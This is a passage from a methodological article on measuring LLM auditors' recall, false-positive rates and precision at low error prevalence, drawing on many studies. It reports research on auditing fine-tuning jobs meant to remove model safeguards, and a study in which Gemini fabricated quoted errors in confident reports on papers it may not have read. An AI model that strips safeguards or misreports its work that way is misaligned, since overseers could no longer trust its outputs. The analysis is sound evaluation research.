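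| | GPT-5.1 alone | GPT-5.1 with lookups | Sonnet 4.6 alone | Sonnet 4.6 with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83.7% | 96.7% | 78.1% | 99.0% |
| FPR | 41.1% | 47.8% | 12.7% | 43.1% |
| Accuracy in the test | 72.3% | 76.3% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Accuracy at 2% prevalence | 59.4% | 53.1% | 87.1% | 57.7% |
| Precision at 2% prevalence | 4.0% | 4.0% | 11.2% | 4.5% |

Lookups made GPT-5.1 more accurate in the test but would make it less accurate at a prevalence of 2%. Under the bell-curve model, both auditors discriminated better with their tools (*d′* rose from 1.2 to 1.9 for GPT-5.1 and from 1.9 to 2.5 for Sonnet), but their thresholds also fell. If Sonnet had kept its original FPR of 12.7% when using the program, it would have caught about 91% of the flawed references, compared with 78% without it.

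Kim and colleagues think the false alarms rose because the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Real papers are often missing from one database or another. To isolate the effect, the team replaced the model with fixed rules and searched three databases for each title.

| Rule | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% | 2.3% |
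| Flag if most databases lack it | 41.7% | 20.1% | 4.1% |
| Flag if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% | 9.5% |

The strictest rule has a low false-positive rate, but it misses three quarters of the errors because many flawed references have the title of a real paper but the wrong authors or venue. Finding those errors requires comparing the other details too.

### A two-stage checker

The team's program, bibtex-updater, makes that comparison. By itself it has a recall of 82.0% and an FPR of 5.1%. Kim and colleagues also used it as the first stage of a cascade, where it classifies the clear cases and sends the rest to a language model that can look things up. It classified 882 of the 1,119 references and sent on the other 237. With Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the cascade had a recall of 99.0% and an FPR of 3.7%, counting references that neither stage could resolve as flagged.

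At a prevalence of 2%, the cascade with Sonnet as the second stage would have a precision of about 35%, compared with about 25% for the program alone. Cascades with GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 as the second stage would reach about 34%. The Sonnet cascade's accuracy would be 96.4%, still lower than the 98% for flagging nothing.

Kim and colleagues warn that these results are an upper bound. They developed the program alongside the benchmark, and the error categories partly mirror the program's checks. The program may do worse on errors its designers didn't anticipate.

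Sonnet flagged 151 of the 237 references it received, left 84 undecided and passed two. Flagging all 237 would have given almost the same recall and FPR, so the language model contributed very little to the result. The published rates imply that at most 21 of the 237 were valid. At a prevalence of 2%, valid references could make up as much as 85% of those the first stage sends to Sonnet, and the test contains too few to measure how Sonnet would handle them.

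A separate test on biomedical references, which are mostly outside what the program usually handles, supports the same conclusion. The program left 71% of the valid references undecided. After Sonnet judged the undecided references, the cascade's recall was 97.5% and its FPR was 18.9%. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 9.5% instead of 35%.

### Rates that change after the test

These projections assume that recall and the FPR stay constant, but Kim and colleagues found several cases in which they changed. Most of the models flagged far more valid references when the cited papers were from 2024 and 2025, probably because they had seen few or none of those papers in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro's FPR rose from 5.0% to 25.0% and its recall from 47.6% to 62.6%, so its precision at 2% prevalence would fall from 16.3% to 4.9%. This matters because new submissions cite many recent papers.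 The two Claude models held steady, although they may have seen these papers in training.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 with the same prompt and settings in May and September 2026.

| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | September |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 75.2% | 90.6% |
| FPR | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Accuracy in the test | 83.3% | 87.8% |
| Accuracy at 2% prevalence | 92.4% | 84.7% |
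| Precision at 2% prevalence | 17.6% | 10.7% |

Repeating only the benchmark would show an improvement, but someone checking mostly valid references would get more than twice as many false alarms. The team attributes the difference to changes in the online service behind the model's name. In a smaller experiment, rewording the prompt changed a model's FPR by 10 to 37 points but hardly changed how the models ranked. A published ranking is therefore more likely to hold in a new setting than a published FPR.

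### Single steps in long tasks

Errors can also be rare within one piece of work. An agent that operates a phone may take dozens of actions, only one or two of them wrong. For *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) needed to find the first wrong step in recordings of such agents so that other agents could start from that point and try to recover. They used a Gemini-based detector whose first stage flagged possible wrong steps and whose second stage checked each one against what appeared on the screen afterwards. They counted the earliest confirmed wrong step as the first error.

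The team tuned the detector for precision at the expense of recall, because a false flag would start a recovery experiment in the wrong place. On human-labelled steps, 90.8% of its flags were correct. If 9% of steps were wrong and a detector with this precision caught only half of them, its accuracy would still be 95%, compared with 91% for a detector that never flagged anything.

In this example, the FPR would be only 0.5%, but a flawless 20-step task would still have about a 10% chance of at least one false flag if false flags were independent across steps. This is a strong reason to set a high threshold. But missed errors can also lead the detector to mark the wrong starting point. If each recording had two wrong steps and the detector had an independent 50% chance of catching each, then in a third of the recordings where it caught anything, it would miss the first error and mark the second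 as the starting point.

### Radiology reports

The best evidence here on auditing real documents with naturally occurring errors comes from radiology. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 emergency reports from a hospital in Guangzhou. The errors included findings left out of the report's conclusion, misspellings and confusions of left and right. The model flagged 207 reports. Two senior radiologists reviewed each flag and confirmed 117, a precision of 56.5%.

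Reviewers would therefore have to check about 1.8 flags for each real error. For citations at 2% prevalence, they would have to check about 2.8 flags per real error with the two-stage checker, and between 6 and 39 with the DOI lookup or any of the three models that looked nothing up. Shen and colleagues judged 17 of the 90 false alarms potentially useful, for example because the suggested change made the conclusion clearer. The study was retrospective, so it doesn't show how doctors would have handled the flags during a shift.

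Shen and colleagues give the error rate of the reports as 14.6% (117 of 800). This is a lower limit, because it leaves out any errors the model missed. They don't report how many errors were in the 593 reports the model passed, so its recall is unknown. The table narrows down some of the other measures by showing what they would be if recall had been perfect, or equal to the share of injected errors the model found in two of the team's earlier tests.

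| Assumed recall | Flawed reports | FPR | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 117 | 13.2% | 88.8% | 85.4% |
| 84.4% | 139 | 13.6% | 86.0% | 82.6% |
| 51.2% | 229 | 15.8% | 74.8% | 71.4% |

The FPR changes little because most reports are clean in all three cases. Accuracy depends much more on the unknown number of misses, but the model is always 3.4 points more accurate than never flagging, because the difference comes only from the 117 true positives and 90 false positives. A test can therefore show that an auditor beats this baseline on accuracy even when the number of errors it missed is unknown.

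Precision was much lower than the 91.5% in the preceding test with injected errors. Errors were more common in that test, which had 50 flawed reports and 50 clean ones, but that may not explain the whole drop. The FPR was also lower in that test. Five of the 100 reports had a false alarm, so the FPR on clean reports was at most 10%, compared with at least 13.2% on the 800 real reports. However, five reports are too few to rule out chance as the reason for this difference.

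The test results were also unstable. Using a prompt with no examples, DeepSeek-R1 raised false alarms on 16.5% of the first 200 test reports. When the team retested it on a random 100 of those reports, it raised false alarms on 4%. Random selection is very unlikely to produce such a large gap, and the paper doesn't explain it.

It is also unclear how far the error rate applies to other reports, because the paper's methods section calls the 800 reports unverified but its abstract calls them verified. Reports that a senior doctor had already corrected would presumably contain fewer errors. Shen and colleagues warn against applying the model's precision to settings with a different error rate. If only 2% of reports contained an error and the model's recall and FPR stayed the same, its precision would be at most about 13%, even if it had caught every error in the 800 reports.

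Shen and colleagues note that most earlier studies of language models proofreading radiology reports used artificial errors. Their study shows that checking flags on real reports is feasible, since the radiologists had to assess only 207 of the 800 reports. To measure recall, they would also have had to look for errors in the reports the model did not flag.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

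An organisation can work out the highest FPR it can accept from the number of flags its staff have time to check. Kim and colleagues estimate that a conference the size of NeurIPS receives about 10,000 submissions with 50 references each, or half a million references. If its staff could deal with 5,000 false alarms, the checker's FPR could be at most about 1%. The organisation can then judge the checker by how many errors it catches at that FPR.

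An auditor that answers only yes or no has a single recall and FPR, so it may never reach the target. Filtering verdicts by the auditor's stated confidence can help a little. When Kim and colleagues set aside the tenth of verdicts in which Sonnet 4.6 was least confident, its FPR fell from 16.1% to 11.9%. An auditor that scores every item is more flexible, because each score threshold has its own recall and FPR.

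Plotting all these pairs gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a random flawed item gets a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. An auditor that guesses has an area of 0.5, and a perfect one has an area of 1. The area doesn't depend on a threshold or on prevalence, but it can be a poor guide to performance at a very low FPR.

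Companies let customers fine-tune language models, or train them further, on their own data, and some customers may do this to remove a model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 audit fine-tuning jobs and give each a risk score from 0 to 10. With each set of tools, it audited eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones 20 times each, making 160 audits of harmful jobs and 100 of harmless ones. The table compares three sets of tools. The basic set let the auditor read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and run a safety test adapted to the job.

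| Tools | Area under the curve | Recall at 0% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic set | 0.865 | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Basic set and a data summariser | 0.811 | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| Basic set, summariser and Python | 0.811 | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The basic set has the largest area, but at a 1% FPR the auditor caught more harmful jobs with all the tools. The other two sets have the same area, but recall at that FPR is 4.2% with one and 56.2% with the other. The area can't reflect this difference well because it averages recall over every possible FPR. The part of the curve below 1% contributes at most 0.01, and most of the area comes from FPRs that no company would accept.

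The FPR target also has a large effect on precision. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of fine-tuning jobs were harmful. With all the tools and an FPR of 1%, about 36% of the auditor's flags would be correct. Allowing an FPR of 5% would raise recall by only 3.9 points, to 60.1%, but would reduce precision to about 11%.

However, recall at such a low FPR is hard to measure. With 100 harmless audits, an FPR of 1% means one false alarm. If the company allowed none, recall with all the tools would fall from 56.2% to 6.2%, while recall with the basic set would be 45.3%. The choice between the two sets of tools therefore depends on a single harmless audit with a high score. Even if the audits were independent, one false alarm in 100 would be compatible with a true FPR of more than 5%. They were not independent, because they covered only five harmless jobs, and a sixth job could have reversed the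 ranking of the two sets again.

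## Whether injected errors are a fair test

Most of the recall figures so far come from errors that researchers injected. They are a good guide to recall in practice only if the answer key correctly marks which items contain errors and the auditor finds real errors about as often as injected ones. Several research teams have checked these assumptions and found problems, sometimes in their own benchmarks.

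### Traces of the injection

Panda injected errors into company accounts with a program that changed a figure by a set percentage and kept the decimals. Raising $532 million by 0.5%, for example, gives $534.66 million, which stands out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors in the sample, but it cited the unusual decimals in some of its explanations. Panda therefore rounded the injected figures to match the rest of the statement and repeated the test with three models. Qwen's accuracy after rounding can be calculated from its recall and false-positive rate.

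| | Recall, unrounded → rounded | FPR in both versions | Accuracy, unrounded → rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% → 79.0% | 0% | 100% → 87.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5% → 83.9% | 74.4% | 65.7% → 60.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% → 66.1% | 51.2% | 59.0% → 59.0% |

Rounding the injected figures does not alter the clean statements, so the FPR could hardly have changed. The loss of accuracy therefore equals the loss of recall multiplied by prevalence. For Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy falls by 12.4 points in this sample, where 59% of the statements are flawed, but it would fall by only 0.2 points at a prevalence of 1%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy in a realistic mix of documents would probably not notice that the auditor had been relying on stray decimals.

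Rounding may also have made a few injected changes too small to count as errors. The smallest was $0.5 million, and the prompt told the models to ignore differences within one unit of rounding. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 13 errors after rounding, and it may have been right to pass some of them.

### Faulty answer keys

An injected change can break more rules than its designer intended. Xue found this in an early version of his test of trading and tool-use logs. In the trading logs, an agent proposes how much of a portfolio to hold in one asset, a risk check approves or reduces the amount, and the log must record any change. In one example, the limit is 0.35 but the log shows a proposal and an approval of 0.56, which breaks one rule. Changing the proposal to 0.28 leaves the approved amount over the limit and breaks a second rule, because the approved amount now differs from the proposal with no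 record of the change.

The early answer key listed only the first of these two violations, so correctly reporting the unrecorded change counted as a false positive. Fixing the key removed this penalty, but auditors still often missed the other violation.

The prompts may have contributed to this. All 120 trading prompts stated that exactly one record had been tampered with, and all 80 tool-use prompts stated that exactly one step contained a single defect. On logs with two defects, the auditors reported exactly one of them in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and type of log. Xue doesn't attribute this to the wording, since one altered record can break several rules. Such a prompt also implies that no item is clean, so it can't be used to measure the FPR.

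On the early two-defect trading logs, naming the relevant rule in the prompt raised recall for the original violation from 30% to 83% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 32% to 93% for GLM-5. Xue did not report precision for these runs, so naming the rule may also have increased false findings.

For the later test of 300 logs, Xue made three versions of each of 100 logs, with zero, one and two defects, and told the auditors that a log might contain any number of defects. He accepted a log only if two separately written sets of rule checks agreed on its answer key. In the table, "original defect" means the defect that appears in both the one-defect and two-defect versions. The figures for the original defect combine all three sources of logs, and the number of exact answers on one-defect logs is calculated from Xue's totals.

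| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original defect reported when alone | 92/100 | 78/100 |
| Original defect reported when a second was present | 81/100 | 37/100 |
| Exactly right answer, no defects | 1/100 | 55/100 |
| Exactly right answer, one defect | 7/100 | 46/100 |
| Exactly right answer, two defects | 21/100 | 7/100 |

GLM-5 found the original defect less than half as often when the log also contained a second one. Recall fell in five of the six combinations of model and log source, and three of the drops were still significant after correction for the number of tests. In the sixth, DeepSeek on tool-use logs, recall rose from 90% to 95%. A test with one error per document may therefore overstate how many errors an auditor would find in a document that has several. But Xue tested only two models and one kind of defect pair.

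When an item contains several injected errors, a blatant one might distract the auditor from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which put four errors in each altered research paper, acknowledges this possibility. Testing it would have required copies with a single error, which were too expensive for that study.

An answer key can also contain errors that nobody could find. Panda removed three items from his sample because the altered figure wasn't shown, and they were among 119 such errors in the full set of 1,942. Counting all 119 would have limited recall to 94% even for a perfect auditor. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) describes a similar problem with questions about company filings. The person who wrote each answer had read the whole filing, but the model received only an excerpt. If the evidence was outside the excerpt, the benchmark counted the question as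 merely difficult.

### Real errors in supposedly clean items

Researchers usually inject errors into real documents, some of which already contain mistakes. Suppose a test has 10,000 items, of which 100 contain injected errors and another 50 contain real errors that nobody noticed. Suppose also that an auditor catches 90% of errors of either kind and flags 1% of the error-free items.

| | According to the answer key | With the 50 unnoticed errors included |
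|---|---|---|
| Flawed items | 100 | 150 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 135 |
| False flags | about 144 | about 99 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| FPR | 1.45% | 1% |
| Precision | 39% | 58% |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.9% |

The auditor gets 45 false positives for finding real errors. This hardly changes accuracy, but it raises the FPR by almost half and makes most of the flags seem wrong. If *u* is the share of supposedly clean items that contain an error, then

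measured FPR = true FPR + *u* × (recall − true FPR)

Here *u* is 50/9,900, or about 0.5%. For auditors with the same true FPR, the mistake raises the measured FPR more when recall is higher. An auditor with the same true FPR but a recall of only 40% would have a measured FPR of 1.2%, lower than that of the auditor with 90% recall. A perfect auditor would have a measured FPR of 0.5% and a measured precision of 67%.

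Such errors are common in long documents. Lovering, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents*, had financial experts add one inconsistency to each of 375 test documents, mostly financial and economic reports. GPT-5 found 64% of the added inconsistencies but also reported many that the experts had not added. The team checked a sample of these extra findings and judged just over half to be real. In 50 research papers on language technology, 136 of 196 such findings were real. A score based only on the answer key would have counted all 136 as false positives.

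The remedy is to have people check every flag on a supposedly clean item. In the example with 10,000 items, they would read about 144 items and find 45 of the 50 unnoticed errors. The key would still list the other five as clean because the auditor missed them. The checkers may also disagree. In the study by Lovering and colleagues, the financial experts initially agreed on only 58.8% of the findings and had to settle the rest by discussion.

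Researchers can reduce the problem by starting with carefully reviewed documents. Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PaperAudit-Bench*, used papers that leading AI conferences had chosen for oral presentation, because they expected these to have few obvious errors. They still caution that a finding may be correct even if it matches no injected error. The injected errors need checking too. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a manual check of 40 injected errors, ten of each type, to confirm that they were genuine.

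### Flags for the wrong reason

As with the missing lines in Panda's accounts, an auditor can flag a flawed item for the wrong reason and still get credit. The FPR gives a rough idea of how often this happens. Suppose the auditor truly finds a share *s* of the injected errors, and flags the remaining flawed items as often as it flags clean ones. Then

recall = *s* + (1 − *s*) × FPR, so *s* = (recall − FPR) / (1 − FPR)

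On Panda's unrounded accounts, Qwen had a recall of 93.5% and an FPR of 74.4%, so *s*, the estimated share of errors that it really found, was about 75%. On the rounded accounts, *s* was only about 37%, half as high, although recall fell by less than 10 points. The estimate assumes that Qwen's mistaken reasons for flagging are equally common in clean and flawed statements.

A more direct method is localisation scoring, which gives credit only if the auditor also identifies where the error is. Panda's rule-based checker flagged 52.8% of the injected errors in the full set but named the altered figure in only 62.6% of those cases, so its recall under localisation scoring is about 33%. Requiring the exact figure may be too strict, because a mismatch between two figures doesn't show which one is wrong, and a human reviewer would probably find the error from either.

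Localisation matters most when an auditor invents its findings. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) put three errors into each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a claim with its meaning reversed, and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers, varying how many papers it received at a time.

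| Papers in each request | Papers tested | Injected errors found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3/6 (50%) | 19–81% |
| 3 or 7 | 10 | 18/30 (60%) | 42–75% |
| 8 | 48 | 4/144 (2.8%) | 1–7% |

In the last group, the model still returned fluent reports with page numbers and explanations, but it reported phrases that weren't in any of the papers, such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster". Scoring the auditor only on whether it flagged each paper would have counted these inventions as successes, because every paper contained an error. In one case, the model gave the right location but reported "disco dance" instead of "volcano dance", so checking the location alone isn't always enough either.

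Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to larger batches, but the model found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven papers, and a batch of eight is barely larger. They also gave the model links to the papers instead of the text, and they acknowledge that it may have failed to retrieve them. The study covers one model with one run per condition, and only two papers in the first group. Still, it shows that an auditor can produce a convincing report about documents it may not have read. A program can catch invented quotations by checking that each quoted phrase appears in the document, but it can't check whether the auditor is right to object to a phrase that does appear.

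Researchers must judge how strictly to compare findings with the key. Lovering and colleagues used three scores. The first measured how closely the quoted passages matched those the experts had marked, the second compared the descriptions of the problem, and the third came from a language model that decided whether the finding matched the injected inconsistency. GPT-5 scored 33, 45 and 64 out of 100, respectively. The first score penalised small differences in the quoted text, so the 33 doesn't mean that GPT-5 found only a third of the inconsistencies. The team used the third score as recall, after confirming on 200 responses that the judging model's decisions almost always matched people's.

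These scores used the best match in each list, so a longer list could raise a score but never lower it. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, limits this advantage by counting only an auditor's top 3 or top 10 answers. But an auditor could then lose credit by listing real errors that the researchers had missed. For this reason, Lovering and colleagues decided against asking for a single answer.

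A checker's score for detecting errors is sometimes close to its score for locating them. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) tested a checker on 524 items in matched sets of four, and half of the items contained an inconsistency. The checker flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent items and 0.6% of the consistent ones. It also named the correct medical finding in 97.3% to 98.1% of the inconsistent items, depending on the training run, so very few of its correct flags can have been for the wrong reason.

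### Do injected errors resemble natural ones?

Even with a perfect answer key and strict scoring, injected errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The difficulty depends partly on which model writes them. Tu and colleagues had eight models inject errors into the same papers. On average, auditors found 62% of the errors written by GPT-5 but only 43% of those written by Grok-4. Models were also often more precise when auditing errors they had written themselves, so a company that uses the same model to inject errors and to find them may get an overly favourable result.

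Researchers also decide which injected errors to keep. When the *FLAWS* team extended its benchmark beyond machine learning, only 7% of the errors written by GPT-5 and 32% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its checks. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested models on psychology papers. The models found nearly all of the first errors, so the researchers made harder ones, partly by deleting text. An auditor's recall on such a test depends partly on how difficult the designers wanted the errors to be.

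*SciReview* tries to get closer to natural errors by having experts in each field write plausible conceptual mistakes, explain them and leave out trivial ones. A more direct approach is to compare injected errors with real mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) took 100 calculation mistakes that a model had made in multiplication and generated 10,000 injected errors at each of the same steps. The model's own mistake was nearly always among them. This comparison is feasible for arithmetic, where a step can go wrong in relatively few ways, but would be much harder for a contract. Even with this overlap, training on the injected errors did not teach the models to correct their own.

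Few studies have tested the same auditor on both injected and real errors. Shen and colleagues did so with radiology reports, but they didn't measure recall on the real errors. Lovering and colleagues measured recall on natural inconsistencies in financial reports and research papers. Financial analysts had found the inconsistencies in the reports, and researchers had corrected the ones in their own papers in a later version.

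| | Documents | Average length in tokens | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected, mostly financial and economic documents | 375 | 63,000 | 64% (GPT-5) |
| Natural, financial reports | 45 | 48,000 | 7–11% (best models) |
| Natural, research papers | 25 | 20,000 | 48% (GPT-5) |

The drop on financial reports is large, and length doesn't explain it, since those documents were shorter on average. Most of their inconsistencies involved sums over long tables, and identifying an inconsistency in these reports required 19 pieces of evidence on average, compared with about five for an injected one. Injected inconsistencies might have been just as hard to find in the same tables. For the research papers, finding 12 of 25 inconsistencies is compatible with a true recall of 30% to 67%, so the difference from 64% may be due to chance. *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within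 documents?* (2026), an update from Kensho, the company behind the benchmark, reports that the newer GPT-5.5 found 76% of the injected inconsistencies.

There is reason to expect lower recall on natural errors than on injected ones, because authors and editors usually correct the mistakes they notice before publication, and those that remain tend to be hard to see. Injected errors haven't been through that process. Results on *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a 2025 benchmark of serious errors in 83 published papers, are consistent with this. According to Parekh and colleagues, no model found more than 21.1% of the errors or had a precision above 6.1%. However, some of the findings that didn't match the benchmark's listed errors may have been real errors, and the models are now old.

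Tests with natural errors are also biased, because they include only errors that somebody eventually found. Lovering and colleagues note that the research papers in their test are skewed towards inconsistencies that people could find and fix. An auditor's recall may be higher on these than on errors that nobody has noticed yet.

Injection is still the best way to answer some questions. It lets researchers compare two versions of a document that differ only in the error, and vary only the error's size or location, which usually isn't possible with natural errors. Software engineers have long used injected faults to evaluate their tests. Xue cites a 2014 study by Just and colleagues in which tests that caught more injected faults also tended to catch more real ones.

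That correlation supports using injected errors to rank auditors, but it doesn't show that recall will be the same on natural errors. Lovering and colleagues' results loosely fit this distinction. The best commercial models beat the open models on both injected inconsistencies and natural ones in financial reports, but recall was far lower on the natural ones. The comparison on natural inconsistencies used only 45 reports, so it depends on a handful of detections. For a stronger test, researchers could take documents with a known natural error, correct it, inject an error of the same type in the same table or paragraph, and give the same auditor both the original and the altered version.

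## Estimating the measures when errors are scarce

Even with a perfect answer key and realistic errors, a small test gives only a rough idea of an auditor's recall and FPR. Researchers usually express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval works well for small counts. If an auditor flags *k* of *n* items, the interval is

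(*k* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* / (*n* + *z*²) × √( *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4 )

with *z* = 1.96. For recall, *n* is the number of flawed items, and for the FPR it is the number of clean ones.

### How many items a test needs

Suppose a company tests an auditor on a random sample of 1,000 documents, 10 of which contain an error, and the auditor catches 8 of the 10. Its observed recall is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%, so it may miss anywhere from about 6% to half of all errors. The 990 clean documents don't narrow this range, because recall is calculated only from the documents that contain errors.

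| Errors in the test | Errors caught | 95% interval for recall | Random documents needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 40 | 67–89% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 10,000 |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% | 40,000 |

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built language-model scanners that search the records of AI agents' test runs for faults in the tests. They recommend using about 100 confirmed faults to estimate a scanner's recall, which gives a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points or less. They note that finding 100 is hard, because if such faults were common, somebody would presumably have noticed them already. In their own test, people reviewed 167 records for broken tools and confirmed only 10 cases.

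Small numbers of clean items cause a similar problem for the FPR. In the study by Ulesov and colleagues, one auditor passed all 48 clean backtests. The simplest textbook interval for its FPR would run from zero to zero, which implies more certainty than the sample can support, as *SignalCount* (2026) points out about a similar case. When *k* is zero, the upper Wilson limit is *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), or 7.4% for 48 items. An auditor with a true FPR of 7.4% would still pass all 48 about one time in 40.

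| Clean items, none flagged | Upper limit for the FPR | Precision at that limit (1% prevalence, full recall) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 7.4% | 12% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 21% |
| 380 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 3,800 | 0.1% | 91% |

The exact limit depends on the convention, so a paper that reports one should include the convention used. *SignalCount* uses the error rate at which there is still a 10% chance of drawing a sample with no errors, which is 4.7% for 48 items.

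A test that is too small to establish precision may still be large enough to compare two auditors. Ulesov and colleagues' auditor flagged 10 of the 48 clean strategies with the closed prompt. The interval for that false-positive rate, 12% to 34%, doesn't overlap with the interval for the clean-aware prompt, 0% to 7.4%. All these intervals assume that the items are independent, which matters because twenty audits of the same document provide much less information than audits of twenty documents.

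### Enriched test sets

Random sampling is wasteful when errors are rare, because nearly all the effort goes into confirming that clean documents are clean. Researchers can instead test on many known errors and then reweight the results to the prevalence they expect in use. If *π* is the prevalence in the test and *p* the expected one, each flawed item gets a weight of *p*/*π* and each clean item a weight of (1 − *p*)/(1 − *π*). Adding up the weights of the flagged items gives

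precision = *p* × recall / ( *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × FPR )

If a test set has 200 flawed and 800 clean items and the expected prevalence of flawed items is 1%, each flawed item gets a weight of 0.05 and each clean item a weight of about 1.24. Each false alarm therefore counts about 25 times as much as a correct flag. Reweighting corrects the mix of items but also magnifies any chance error in the number of false alarms.

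*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) took this approach further by giving different weights to different kinds of clean items. It used AMLworld, a set of synthetic bank transactions. One of AMLworld's test sets has 1,015,669 transactions, of which 1,251 (0.12%) are part of money-laundering schemes, and asking a language model about each transaction would take more than a million prompts. A smaller sample with natural proportions would not have saved many prompts, because the smallest one the team found that reproduced F1 to within 5 points had 641,000 transactions.

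They therefore kept all 1,251 illicit transactions and selected 2,502 legitimate ones, cutting the total by a factor of 271. They used scores from conventional classifiers to choose the legitimate ones. They kept all 363 that looked most suspicious, since these were most likely to cause false alarms, and drew the other 2,139 at random from three groups of differing difficulty. They weighted each transaction by one divided by its chance of selection, a method Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. The 363 suspicious transactions each count once, while each of the 2,139 drawn at random stands for about 474 on average.

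For a given set of verdicts, recall is exactly the same on the reduced set as on the full set, because the reduced set keeps every illicit transaction. Precision on the full set is estimated by weighting. For example, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 33.3% on the reduced set, where a third of the transactions are illicit. Weighting corrects this to 0.123%, the detector's precision on the full set.

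The weights greatly changed the results of the seven language models the team tested. With example cases in the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B had a recall of 96.4% and an unweighted precision of 34.0%. Its weighted precision was only 1.01 times that of flagging everything, and the other models did about as badly. These results are weak evidence of what the models can do, because the prompts never marked which transaction to judge, and about 9% of them omitted it.

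In the team's tests on conventional classifiers, the sampling method usually estimated F1 well, with a typical error of at most 2.6 points, compared with 4.4 to 7.4 points for uniform sampling of legitimate transactions. But the average 95% interval was 27 to 55 points wide. One reason is that each false alarm found outside the suspicious group counts as hundreds in the estimate. If an auditor caught every illicit transaction and raised 4 such false alarms, its estimated precision would be about 40%, and with 6 it would be about 31%. The intervals were also wider than necessary, since they contained the true value in at least 99.6% of draws.

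### Test items that are harder than real ones

Reweighting assumes that the flawed items in the test resemble real flawed items and that the clean items resemble real clean ones. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) describes a case where they didn't. Six language models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, then received follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer, which combined fixed rules with a language model, flagged answers for unsupported claims. Crayton checked the scorer's verdicts on two samples, one weighted towards difficult answers and one balanced across models and prompts.

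After a neutral follow-up, which only asked the model to reconsider, the same scorer had a precision of 66.7% (interval 45–83%) on the difficult sample and 95.8% (23 of 24 flags, interval 80–99%) on the balanced one. The intervals overlap slightly, so chance may account for part of the difference.

Across all prompts, precision was 68% on the difficult sample and 87% on the balanced one. Part of the gap is there because unsupported claims were rarer in the difficult sample (31% against 43%), but reweighting it to 43% raises its precision only to 78%. The rest is there because the scorer caught 66% of the unsupported claims in the difficult sample and 97% in the balanced one. Hard cases are useful for finding out how an auditor fails, but reweighting them by prevalence alone can't estimate its everyday performance.

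A single accuracy figure can also hide differences between groups of items. On the balanced sample, the scorer's accuracy was 92% and its F1 was 0.916, but its FPR ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38) for one prompt to 33.3% (7 of 21) for another. With so few clean answers per prompt, a test for differences in FPR was not significant (*p* = 0.105). Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference would take about 292 clean answers per prompt.

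These differences matter most to someone using an auditor to compare groups. On 300 matched sets of answers, the scorer found unsupported claims 9.3 points more often when the follow-up expressed certainty than when it was neutral. Crayton's reference, a separate language model, gave a difference of 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The reference may be wrong too, since no person labelled the answers. A firm comparing error rates between two departments could be misled in the same way if its auditor raised more false alarms on one department's documents.

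### Missed errors in live use

Once an auditor is in use, people usually check only the documents it flags. This measures precision directly but not recall. Auditor A from the earlier example flagged 1,080 of 10,000 documents, and 90 of its flags were correct. Its measured precision would be 8.3% whether it had missed 10 errors or 1,000.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes this problem in a study that used a language model to label job advertisements as remote or not. The model was almost always right when it labelled a job as remote, so checking only those labels would have found few errors. But it missed many remote jobs, and the misses were unevenly spread. In the fields where remote work was most likely, up to 26% of the advertisements not labelled as remote were for remote jobs.

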